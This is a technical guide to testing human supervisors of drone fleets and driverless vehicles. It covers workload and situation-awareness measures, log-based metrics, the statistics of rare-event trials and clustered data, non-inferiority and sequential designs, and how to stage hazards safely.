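The usual instrument for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of these six items and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times an item wins is its weight:

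workload = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

If a supervisor rates mental demand 80 (weight 5), time pressure 70 (weight 4), effort 60 (weight 3), frustration 40 (weight 2), performance 30 (weight 1) and physical demand 10 (weight 0), the weighted average is 970/15, or about 65. Participants in a flight-simulator study, *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance*, completed the questionnaire in about 30 seconds after each 20-minute phase.

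Researchers disagree about what the resulting number means. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. Its own experiment produced little evidence that the NASA-TLX agreed with another workload questionnaire or detected the differences that designers of computer interfaces care about. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock) describes the broader problem that ratings often fail to agree with physiological measures and performance. If the three do not agree, a low rating cannot establish that a supervisor has spare capacity.

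Workload ratings are useful, but they can miss differences in performance. In the air-taxi experiment that supplied Saephan and Sadler with their call lengths, the 12 pilots rated their workload near the maximum when they handled radio calls for 12 aircraft, and significantly lower with four. Their ratings did not differ significantly between voice radio, digital messages and a mixture of the two, although they responded substantially faster by voice and also made the most errors that way. Anyone choosing a communication system from the ratings alone would have missed this trade-off between speed and accuracy.

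A team can check the ratings against activity logs. It can use the start and end times of each task to calculate how much of the time the supervisor was busy, how long requests waited and how many were waiting at once. These measures also need careful definitions. Saephan and Sadler timed each call from the first press of the microphone button to the end of the exchange, and left out 42 of 1,117 calls that did not follow the standard pattern. In 26 of those 42, the pilot had failed to repeat the controller's instruction back. Leaving such calls out was reasonable for a model of waiting times, but a safety trial should keep them and score them as errors.

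### Situation awareness

Researchers can test what supervisors know by asking them questions with right and wrong answers. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks about the situation. A drone supervisor might have to say which aircraft has the weakest battery (perception), whether any two are in conflict (understanding) and which will need help next (prediction). The experimenter compares the answers with the true state of the simulation.

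*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 reviews covering 38 ways of measuring awareness and found the strongest evidence for SAGAT. It recommends leaving the first three minutes undisturbed, then freezing the task at random moments three to six minutes apart, for no more than two minutes and with roughly 10 to 15 questions each time. A real drone can't be frozen in flight, but a field team could come close by handing the fleet to the backstop and blanking the tested supervisor's screen. The situation would have changed by the time the supervisor returned, so any hazard staged soon afterwards would test how well they recover from the interruption.

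The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators without freezing the task. The operator answers one question at a time, from a colleague or in a message, while the work continues and the displays stay visible. The experimenter records the answer and how long it takes. This suits live operations better, but it can worsen performance or workload. Six of 15 SPAM studies in the reviews that Moens and colleagues examined found such an effect, compared with none of 11 SAGAT studies. Asking "is anything near drone four?" can also prompt the operator to look at drone four, so live questions should avoid the staged hazards and the minutes just before them.

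Even a valid measure of situation awareness does not replace a test of how the supervisor acts. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. A supervisor can understand a conflict perfectly and still choose the wrong manoeuvre, or choose the right one too late. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that requirements for new systems commonly include maintaining or improving awareness, although testers have no single standard way to measure it. Without a standard measure, such a requirement is hard to fail.

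### Feeling in control

Self-ratings are the weakest evidence about awareness, because a supervisor who has not noticed an approaching aeroplane has no reason to worry. Moens and colleagues conclude that self-ratings mainly reflect how confident people are in their awareness, not how aware they are.

The most common self-rating, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), has this difficulty built into its formula. People rate how demanding the situation was, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood it. The score is:

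awareness = understanding + supply − demand

A supervisor who overlooks half the hazards may find the situation pleasantly simple, rate the demand as low, and get a higher score.

The October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues shows how much this can matter. All 18 participants monitored the simulated ground vehicle and drone in three ways: with camera screens, with the vibrating vest while the screens were off, and with both. They did three trials in each of the six conditions and filled in SART and the NASA-TLX after every trial. The average SART scores were:

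| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 |

With the drone, people rated their awareness 5.5 points higher when they could see nothing than when they had four camera views. About 3.3 of those points came from lower ratings of demand and only about 2 from higher ratings of understanding. The vest may have improved their awareness, since it signalled directly where each hazard was. But they may also have felt less burdened because they had less to look at. After each trial, participants reported the number, positions and order of the hazards. The accuracy of those reports could have settled the question, but the paper doesn't include it.

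Workload averaged about 4.7 with the ground vehicle and 5.6 with the drone. The study also found that the vest did not raise workload, but this finding is less secure because the study had less than a 40% chance of detecting a display effect of the size it observed. A tone announced the start of each hazard, so participants did not need to notice for themselves that something was wrong.

The January 2026 tunnel study compared confidence with results. Jiang and colleagues recruited 27 staff and PhD students and classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and five as experienced. Everyone watched the same four recorded robot runs and could intervene once in each. The researchers timed each intervention relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck at its failure point for ten seconds. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, often at the first visible sign of trouble,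 while more experienced people gave the robot time to recover.

Novices were also the most confident, at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for the intermediate group. Yet the robot did not cover significantly more area after novices' help than it did alone, whereas help from the other two groups improved its performance. In the map where the robot did best alone, it never got stuck, but late in the run it re-entered a tunnel it had already explored. Only a few people recognised and corrected this mistake. A trial that stages only obvious breakdowns would not show whether supervisors can spot less obvious errors like this one.

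These numbers are suggestive rather than firm, because only 19 people gave confidence ratings and the experienced group was tiny. The main analysis also treats the 108 interventions as if they came from different people, although each person contributed four, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Still, the pattern is a concern for any company that relies on supervisors' assurances, because the novices were the most confident but gave no measurable help, while the intermediate group gave useful help despite having the least confidence.

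### Eyes, heart and extra tasks

Gaze tracking records where someone looks, for how long and in what order. In a field trial, it can distinguish a supervisor who never looked at the warning from one who looked and did nothing, and these failures need different remedies. But a supervisor can look at something without understanding it. Moens and colleagues describe ten studies that compared gaze with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation for at least one gaze measure. Changing light and glasses also interfere with tracking, so the equipment may work better in a control room than in a car.

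Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light and emotion, and the reviews disagree about whether pupil size tracks awareness. Heart rate is easy to record over a long shift, but it rises with stress and workload as well as with awareness, and it settles too slowly to be a good guide to an 18-second emergency. Both measures are more useful for finding parts of a shift to review than for deciding whether a supervisor passed.

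A secondary task tests spare capacity more directly. The supervisor might press a button whenever a small light comes on, and slower or missed presses suggest that the main job is taking up more attention. But the extra task also changes the job. It can overload a busy supervisor, or it can keep a bored one awake and so make supervision look better than it is. Routine work that is already part of the job, such as acknowledging messages, is a safer choice because it adds nothing new.

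### The link and the alerts

The team needs to record the delay of each message, in both directions, to tell slow equipment apart from human failure. If the time budget allows one second for a command to reach the drone and it takes six, the drone moves too late even though the remote supervisor met the 18-second limit. As with response times, the slowest few delays matter more than the average.

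When the connection drops, the log should include how long it was down and what the supervisor saw, because a frozen map can look exactly like a live one on which nothing is happening. Alert times are equally important, because a supervisor who responds after an alarm has shown only that they can respond to alarms. To test whether the supervisor will catch what the automation misses, the trial must include some staged hazards with no alert. The log should also include false alerts, since a supervisor who has dismissed many of them may dismiss the next real one.

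### A minimum set

A small company can compute the essential measures from ordinary system logs, a list of staged events and screen recordings. All the clocks must agree to within a fraction of a second, or a command may appear to arrive before the supervisor sent it.

| Measure | How to compute it | Log data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome without the backstop | Replay each event from the moment the backstop acted, and find the closest approach or any boundary crossing | Positions and speeds of all vehicles and aircraft; commands; backstop times |
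| Timely, correct interventions | Hazards handled suitably within the limit, divided by all hazards | Time each hazard became detectable; deadline; commands; list of suitable actions |
| Needless interventions | False alarms per harmless encounter and per hour; harm in replay | All interventions; all harmless encounters; hours on duty; screen recordings |
| Time for each step | Differences between successive timestamps, with misses reported separately | Times of display, acknowledgement, command and vehicle response |
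| Task load | Share of time busy; longest wait; most requests waiting at once | Time each request arrived, and when the supervisor opened and closed it |
| Link quality | Median and slowest 1% of message delays; number and length of dropouts | Times sent and received for every message; connection status |
| Alert performance | Hazards with no alert or a late one; false alerts per hour | Alert times and causes; hazard times |
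| Working conditions | Break down every result above by person, hour of shift and supervision ratio | Anonymous supervisor code; roster; number of vehicles; software and display versions |

If the budget allows one addition, gaze tracking is probably the best choice for a control room, because it helps explain misses. The NASA-TLX workload questionnaire costs almost nothing and may show that supervisors reach their targets only through exhausting effort. Good results on either measure should not turn a failed trial into a pass.

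## How many events, hours and operators are enough

If a company flies delivery drones for 1,000 hours under a new supervision regime and has no collisions, the average rate could still be one collision every 1,000 hours, since a regime with that rate would produce a clean record more than a third of the time. Collisions are too rare for a trial of ordinary size to measure their rate. A few hundred injected events can show much more about how often supervisors succeed, if enough different people take part.

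### Why accident rates are out of reach

If collisions occur at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/T

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate after T hours with no events is about 3/T. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no events in that time. After 1,000 hours without a collision, the drone company can rule out rates above about three collisions per 1,000 hours. EASA's easier target is fewer than one mid-air collision per ten million flight hours, so this bound is 30,000 times the target. To bring the bound down to the target, the company would need 30 million hours without a collision, or about 103 years with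 100 drones each flying eight hours a day.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, an American research organisation, makes the same argument about driverless cars. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. That is the best case, because a real fleet would probably have some fatal crashes. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles.

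Less serious outcomes are easier to study because they are more common. The same calculation for reported injuries gives 3.9 million miles without an injury, but that is still three times the distance Google's test fleet drove autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

All these figures depend on the confidence level. At 99% confidence the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, and at 50% it becomes 0.7. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, so a company that quotes a bound should also state its confidence level. The company must also have looked properly for the events it says did not happen. A drone company that logs only collisions, for example, will report no near misses even if it had many. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was before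 drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

### What large driverless fleets have changed

The largest fleet now has enough miles to settle some of these questions. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about 200 times Google's total in 2015. Its cars had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from the company's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. That difference is far too large to attribute to chance.

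*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion from fewer miles. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Even 50 million miles can be too few once they are divided by city. The rate ranged from 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

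Deaths remain harder to assess. Waymo does not yet report a separate comparison of fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is close to RAND's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. RAND also used a national death rate for all roads, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets.

These records don't help much with testing supervision. They become available only after a service has grown large, and they do not separate the remote assistants' contribution from the cars' own. The miles also come from many software versions, which Waymo pools because separating them would reduce statistical power. In *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019) take the stricter view that road testing before approval has to start again if a failure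 leads to a new software build, because the change may have introduced other faults. A new display or staffing plan raises the same problem for a supervision regime. Most companies have no comparable record anyway. IIHS points out that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and the others do not.

### How many staged events

With injected events, the experimenters decide how many hazards the supervisor meets. If the supervisor succeeds on each independent event with probability R, the probability of n successes in a row is R^n. To show a success rate of at least R with confidence C, the team needs enough events that a regime performing at exactly R would have only a 1 − C chance of a perfect score:

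n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For a success rate of 99% at 95% confidence, this gives ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or 298.1, so the team needs 299 events without a failure. The rule of three gives almost the same answer, since 3/300 is 1%. The team can also plan to allow a failure or two, at the price of a longer trial:

| Success rate to be shown, at 95% confidence | Events if no failures | Events if one failure | Events if two failures |
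|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The 80% in the drone claim could therefore be shown with only 14 conflicts, if supervisors handled every one correctly within 18 seconds. But a plan that allows no failures also rejects many good regimes. Supervisors who succeed 90% of the time, and so fail half as often as the claim allows, would get through 14 events without a failure only 23% of the time. Staging 100 events and allowing up to 13 failures is much fairer. A regime with a true success rate of 90% would then pass 88% of the time, and one at 80% would still pass less than 5% of the time.

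Each of these numbers applies to one kind of hazard under one set of conditions. If 90 of the 100 events occur in the first two hours of an eight-hour shift, the trial has only ten events for judging supervision during the other six hours.

### Why 300 events may be worth only 88

The formula assumes that events are independent, but events faced by the same person are not. Supervisors differ in how well they scan the map, so some will tend to miss several conflicts and others will tend to catch them all. The twenty-fifth success from one supervisor therefore adds less information than the first from a new one.

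Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the proportion of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. In a supervision trial, each cluster is one person's results. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference who faced which event. If ρ is 1, each person either always succeeds or always fails, and one event per person would have been enough. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the number of events a trial needs. With m events per person it is:

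design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose 12 supervisors each face 25 events, 300 in all, and nobody fails. If ρ, the correlation between outcomes for the same supervisor, is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 300 events then carry about as much information as 300/3.4, or 88, independent ones. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 3/88, or about 3.4%, so the company can no longer claim to have shown 99% reliability.

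No value of ρ is well established for drone supervisors. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, though the range is very wide. At 0.2, the same trial would be worth only 52 events. If nobody fails, the trial can't be used to estimate ρ, because there are no differences between people to measure. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) addresses the same difficulty in health surveys. When a survey finds no cases, the effective sample size is undefined, so the standard is to use the full sample size and have a statistician review the result. Using the full sample size would be too generous for a safety trial. The team should choose ρ beforehand, preferably from an earlier trial in which some people failed.

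The 3.4% is an approximation, and probably a cautious one. The exact bound depends on how ability varies among supervisors. Under the common beta-binomial model, it would be nearer 2%, still twice the naive figure.

Adding events for the same 12 people helps surprisingly little. With 100 events each, the total rises to 1,200 but the effective sample only to 110, and with ρ at 0.1 it can never exceed 120. Recruiting more people works much better. These are the numbers needed for an effective sample of 299:

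| Events per supervisor | Design effect | Supervisors | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 84 | 420 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 57 | 570 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 41 | 1,025 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 33 | 3,300 |

Few drone companies can spare 41 supervisors, let alone 84. The 80% claim is more manageable to test. It needs an effective sample of 100, which takes 540 events with 12 supervisors but only 180 with 20.

A trial with few supervisors may also miss the dangerously poor ones. If one supervisor in ten is that poor, a trial with 12 randomly chosen supervisors has a 28% chance of including none of them, however many events it includes.

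A small company can avoid part of this problem by testing every supervisor it employs. The 300 events without a failure then support an average failure rate below about 1% for that group, but not for next year's recruits. They also don't show that each supervisor is that good, because 25 successes from one person are consistent with a failure rate of up to 11%.

The team can work out the hours from the number of events it needs. If it stages one event every four hours on average, to keep hazards fairly rare, 300 events take 1,200 hours of duty. Split among 12 supervisors, that is 100 hours each, or about 12 eight-hour shifts.

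Clustering can also affect ordinary logs, which may contain thousands of requests per person. With 1,000 requests from each remote assistant, the design effect is about 11 even if ρ is only 0.01. Events can also be related because they share a script. If a team builds all 300 events from five scripts, it mostly learns how supervisors handle those five situations.

### Showing that a new regime is no worse

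A small trial that finds "no significant difference" between a new regime and an old one has not shown that the two are equal. Concluding that it has is the most common mistake companies make in these comparisons, and the smaller the trial, the more likely it is to find no significant difference. Suppose supervisors handle 18 of 20 conflicts correctly under the old regime of one drone each, and 15 of 20 under the new regime of five. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points in favour of the new regime to 38 points against it, so the trial is too small to establish whether the regimes are equal.

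A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the new regime is worse by at least a fixed margin. The company passes only if the data rule that out, which means the upper confidence limit on the shortfall must be below the margin. In the example, a company with a margin of 10 points would clearly fail.

If both regimes truly succeed with probability p, the number of events needed under each, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing, is roughly:

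n = 6.2 × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

The 6.2 comes from the chosen confidence and chance of passing. With p at 90%, a margin of 10 points requires about 110 events per regime, 5 points about 450, and 3 points about 1,240. Clustering increases these numbers, but much less if the same supervisors work under both regimes, because differences between people then largely cancel out.

The company should base the margin on its hazard analysis, even if 10 points is the margin it can afford to test. If the old regime succeeds 90% of the time and the operation needs 80%, a loss of 10 points would use up the entire allowance, so the margin has to be smaller. A fall in success from 98% to 95% means two and a half times as many missed hazards, and roughly two and a half times as many resulting accidents. If the old regime fails 2% of the time and the company can accept 30% more failures, the margin is 0.6 points.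 Ruling out a loss that large would take about 6,700 events per regime. At that level of reliability, a small company probably can't prove its case by comparison alone.

Poor experimental work tends to hide differences between groups, which makes a trial that looks for an improvement more likely to fail but a non-inferiority trial easier to pass. For example, if every staged aeroplane appears in the middle of an empty map, both groups will score near 100% and the new regime will look harmless. The trial should therefore include events difficult enough that operators under the old regime fail some of them. Preferably, it should also include a comparison that ought to show a difference, such as the same task with a degraded display.

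Researchers can plan a trial to be useful whether or not the event they are watching for occurs. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the rule of three would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected 16 cases in that population even without the drug, so they added a control group of similar size. A drone company that expects even its best supervisors to miss some hazards should also include a control group.

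### Stopping early

Staged events are expensive and carry some risk, so a team may want to end a trial early if the answer is already clear. It cannot simply check the results every week and stop at the first good one, because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. If the team applies a standard two-sided test at five evenly spaced points during the trial, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

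Sequential designs allow these repeated checks. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the team keeps a running score that compares two possibilities. For the drone claim, these could be a good success rate of 90% and a borderline one of 80%. The score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and each failure by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. To match the error rates of the 100-event plan, the regime passes when the score reaches 17.6 and fails when it drops to 0.126. A regime that started with 25 straight successes would pass, and one that started with three straight failures would fail. On average, the test would take about 62 events if the true rate were 90% and about 41 if it were 80%.

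This saves a lot of time, but the calculation again treats events as independent. Twenty-five straight successes might all come from two supervisors on quiet mornings. A sensible plan allows an early pass only after every supervisor has faced events at every stage of the shift. It allows an early fail without this condition, because continuing the trial would keep exposing people to a bad regime.

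Restarting a trial after a failure is a less obvious way of checking repeatedly. Suppose a company needs 59 successes in a row to show 95% reliability, but a supervisor fails on the thirtieth event. The company retrains the supervisor and starts again. If the true rate is exactly 95%, each attempt has about a 5% chance of passing, and ten attempts give the company about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Starting again is justified when the supervision regime has really changed, but the authority still needs to see every attempt, including abandoned ones.

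### Counting earlier evidence

Most companies already have some evidence from simulators, previous trials or an earlier version of the service. Bayesian methods let the team combine this evidence with the new trial's results. The team begins with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it after each event. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, 298 events without a failure give a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which is almost the same number of events as in the ordinary calculation. If the team already has 150 relevant events without a failure and counts them fully, it needs 148 more without a failure.

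The main objection to using earlier data is that somebody has to decide which data are relevant, and that person often works for the company seeking approval. A strong enough prior can decide the outcome before the trial begins. Suppose supervisors handled all 150 conflicts in a simulator but missed three of 50 in the field. The combined failure rate is 1.5%, but the field rate is 6%, so pooling the results hides that real operations are harder.

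The team can give earlier events less weight. If each simulator event counts as half, the 150 count as 75, and the team needs 223 new ones. The disagreement over software versions is also about weight, since pooling gives old miles full weight and starting again gives them none. No formula gives the right weight, so the team should agree it with the authority before the trial and publish the result both with and without the earlier evidence. If the two results lead to different decisions, the one from the field trial alone is safer to rely on, because the trial tested the actual regime.

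### From success rates to accident risk

A success rate on staged events is not yet a measure of safety. To estimate the accident rate, the team has to know how often each hazard occurs in service, and how often a missed hazard ends in harm:

accidents per hour = hazards per hour × failure rate × chance that a failure causes an accident

Only the failure rate comes from the trial. The frequency of hazards comes from ordinary operations, and the chance of harm from replaying encounters in simulation. Suppose a company's logs show eight conflicts in 20,000 flight hours that the automation did not resolve, and its supervisors fail on 10 of 100 staged conflicts. If one missed conflict in a thousand would end in a collision, the estimate is:

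(8 / 20,000) × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.4 collisions per ten million hours

That meets the target of fewer than one. But eight conflicts are too few for a precise estimate, and the true frequency could be as high as 14.4 per 20,000 hours at 95% confidence. The failure rate could be as high as 16%. If both were that high, the risk would be about 1.2 collisions per ten million hours, which misses the target. They are unlikely both to be that high, so this estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, and a simulation that draws each value from its range would give a fairer limit. Even so, the company's margin is thin, and the one-in-a-thousand figure may be the least certain of the three.

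More staged events would reduce only part of this uncertainty, because they don't measure how often real conflicts occur. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the company would have to observe 96 real conflicts to estimate their frequency to within 20%, which would take 240,000 flight hours at the present rate. It would need about 16 conflicts and 40,000 hours to estimate the frequency to within 50%. The company can keep improving these estimates after a limited launch by logging conflicts on every flight.

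The calculation has to treat each kind of hazard separately. Suppose supervisors handle 98% of low-battery warnings correctly but spot only 70% of aircraft that appear without an alert. If the trial stages 50 of each, the average is 84%. If 95% of the hazards in service are battery warnings and the rest are aircraft, the average is about 97%, even though supervisors are no better at spotting aircraft. Neither average measures the collision risk, which depends almost entirely on the 30% of aircraft that supervisors miss.

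## Building and running the trial safely

To find out how many approaching aircraft a supervisor misses, a trial team has to make aircraft approach without warning and without endangering anyone. Surprise makes the results more realistic but the trial riskier, so many design decisions trade realism against safety.

### From the simulator to live operation

Most teams start in a simulator, move to a closed site and only then begin limited live operation. A simulator is the cheapest way to discover that nobody can see a staged hazard, or that the log does not record when it appeared. But simulated drones do not behave exactly like real ones. *Scenario-Based Field Testing of Drone Missions* (Vierhauser, Meixner and Biffl, 2024) calls this mismatch the "simulator-to-reality gap". A closed site adds real aircraft, weather and link delays while keeping bystanders away. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy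 for Air Platforms*, a US Air Force handbook (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), also suggests trying risky manoeuvres on a smaller or slower aircraft first. This is a good way to check the safety equipment, but a slower drone gives the supervisor more time to respond, so these runs should not count as evidence for the claim being tested.

The team should write down the result each stage must produce before the next can begin. TRL's *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019) describes a London trial of an automated minibus that moved from track tests to a public route without passengers. The plan was to carry passengers in a second phase, "subject to findings" from the first. The published safety case gives no threshold for those findings, so an outsider cannot tell which findings would have ruled out carrying passengers.

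A drone trial can reasonably leave the simulator once every script runs, every timestamp reaches the log, and the hazards are neither so easy that everyone succeeds nor so hard that everyone fails. Before leaving the closed site, the team should test the backstop by having a supervisor deliberately do nothing. Suppose supervisors miss one conflict in five, as the 80% claim allows, and the backstop fails one time in twenty. Both would then fail in 1% of conflicts, or about three times in a 300-event trial. Even if the backstop failed only one time in a hundred, the trial would have a 45% chance of at least one such double failure. No team should accept that risk with a real aeroplane on a collision course, so staged conflicts have to be harmless even if the supervisor and the backstop both fail.

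Live operation can begin with a few drones on quiet routes in daylight. Until the team has run the trial in a wider range of conditions, the results support claims only about these.

### Comparing two regimes

Although a trial of an absolute claim does not strictly need a comparison, having one helps explain a bad result. If supervisors of six drones miss a third of the staged aircraft, the company will want to know whether supervisors of one drone would have caught them. The easiest comparison is with last year's results under the old regime, but the weather, traffic and software will also have changed. Randomly assigning supervisors to the two regimes avoids this problem. With 20 supervisors, though, each group has only ten people, and one poor performer can skew the result. A crossover design, in which every supervisor works under both regimes, largely removes that risk.

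The weakness of a crossover is that people improve with practice. Drivers take over faster as they gain experience of automated driving, according to *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, and researchers often vary the order of events to limit the effect. Suppose that, before any practice, supervisors succeed 92% of the time with one drone and 88% with five, and that practice adds four points to whichever regime comes second. If everyone starts with one drone, both regimes score 92% and the trial shows no loss. If half the supervisors start with five drones instead, they score 88% with five and 96% with one. Averaging the two halves gives 94% with one drone and 90% with five, which is the true loss of four points.

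Testing each supervisor under both regimes works only if practice helps equally whichever regime comes first. Someone who has learned to scan a map of five drones may then supervise a single drone differently. The team can check for this by comparing results from only each person's first regime, although that comparison is less precise. A few ordinary shifts without staged events after each switch also give people time to settle in. The team can hide the number of drones from the reviewers who score the supervisors' actions, though not from the supervisors themselves.

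### Choosing the supervisors

Companies have an incentive to enter their best people. The result is then a poor guide to how the staff who will do the job would perform. A random draw from the duty roster is fairer, if it includes recent recruits and leaves out anyone who helped to design the system or the scripts.

*Test Methods for Evaluating Aerial Drones* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, offers a way to check whether participants have ordinary flying skills. Pilots align a drone with a series of buckets and identify small targets inside them, scoring up to 100 points in a test that typically lasts five minutes. A company could test all its staff and compare the participants' scores with everyone else's. These tests measure manual flying and camera work, though, so someone with typical scores could still be unusually good at monitoring six drones.

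Participants should have the training that staff will receive in service, with no extra rehearsal of the staged hazards, because rehearsal can make them look better prepared than they are. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a simulator study of 18 working Boeing 747 pilots by Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways. The events were a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, which adds that pilots responded more slowly when surprised. A drone company that rehearses its scripts with participants is likely to miss how well they would handle emergencies they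 don't expect.

Because the drone claim covers any hour of an eight-hour shift, supervisors should work their normal roster, with its usual breaks, and face staged events throughout. If the service runs at night, the trial has to as well, because alertness usually dips in the early morning and may be worse on the fourth night in a row than on the first. Night trials are expensive, and physical hazards are harder to stage safely in the dark. A company that cannot run night trials can limit its claim to daytime.

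### Staging the hazards

Staged events should come from the hazard analysis, starting with the hazards that the analysis relies on the supervisor most to control. Low-battery warnings should not replace these events just because they take only a few lines of code to stage. Some events should occur while the supervisor is helping another drone. The team also needs harmless encounters that resemble hazards. Each event should have several versions, since the pilots in Casner's study had the most trouble with unfamiliar ones.

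To test a remote supervisor, the team can insert a virtual aeroplane into the data that feeds the map. Livermore and Leonard recommend virtual aircraft for testing automatic collision avoidance, because a real drone can react to them with no risk of hitting them. The method suits remote supervisors particularly well because they would see even a real aeroplane only as a symbol. But it bypasses the sensors, so the team has to test those separately and give the virtual aeroplane the delays, dropouts and position errors of a real one. A physical hazard tests the whole system, including the sensors, and is usually the better choice for a safety driver looking through a windscreen. A soft dummy can stand in for a pedestrian, and a real aeroplane can pass at a safe vertical distance.

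Airport screening systems have long inserted fake guns and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags during normal work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% contained visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside bags. A screener who learns to recognise the fakes could detect all of them and still miss a real weapon.

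After the trial, the drone company can test whether supervisors can tell staged encounters from real ones by asking each of them to sort 40 recorded encounters, half of them staged. Someone guessing would sort 26 or more correctly only about 4% of the time. The people running the trial can also reveal that an event is coming. If an observer always arrives shortly before an event, supervisors will notice. Observers should attend every shift or none, and very few people should know when events are scheduled.

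The timing must also be unpredictable. If every shift contains exactly two events, a supervisor who has seen both can relax. If events instead occur at random, with an average of two per shift, the time since the last event doesn't help predict the next one. There will be no events in 14% of shifts, one in 27%, two in 27%, and three or more in 32%.

### Correcting for too many hazards

Even well-hidden test events are far more frequent than real ones. In the earlier example, the company's automation left eight conflicts unresolved in 20,000 flight hours. A supervisor of six drones would meet one about every 417 hours, or once in 52 shifts. A trial with one test event every four hours presents them about 100 times as often.

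People are more likely to miss a hazard when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second. Drivers who were told after each clip whether they were right missed even the most dangerous hazards at least twice as often when hazards appeared in 4% of clips as when they appeared in 50%. Telling people about the effect beforehand did not reduce it. Judging brief clips is very different from watching a map for hours, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the risk that supervisors will miss rare hazards is a serious concern.

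People also seem to respond faster when hazards are frequent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports average response times of 0.28 seconds when every trial contained a hazard and 1.67 seconds when half did. The two figures come from separate experiments, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

One remedy is to multiply response times by a standard factor. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) used a factor of 1.35 from an earlier study, which raised the average from about 2.6 seconds to 3.55. This method is easy, but a factor developed for drivers may not suit drone supervisors, and multiplying response times doesn't account for hazards that people miss.

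The rate of needless interventions can also be used to correct the trial's results. Suppose supervisors catch 80% of staged conflicts and intervene in 2% of harmless encounters during the trial, but in only 0.5% during ordinary weeks. They are probably quicker to intervene during the trial because they expect trouble. If their ability to tell hazards from harmless encounters (d′) stays the same, then under the bell-curve model they would catch only about 63% of conflicts in ordinary weeks.

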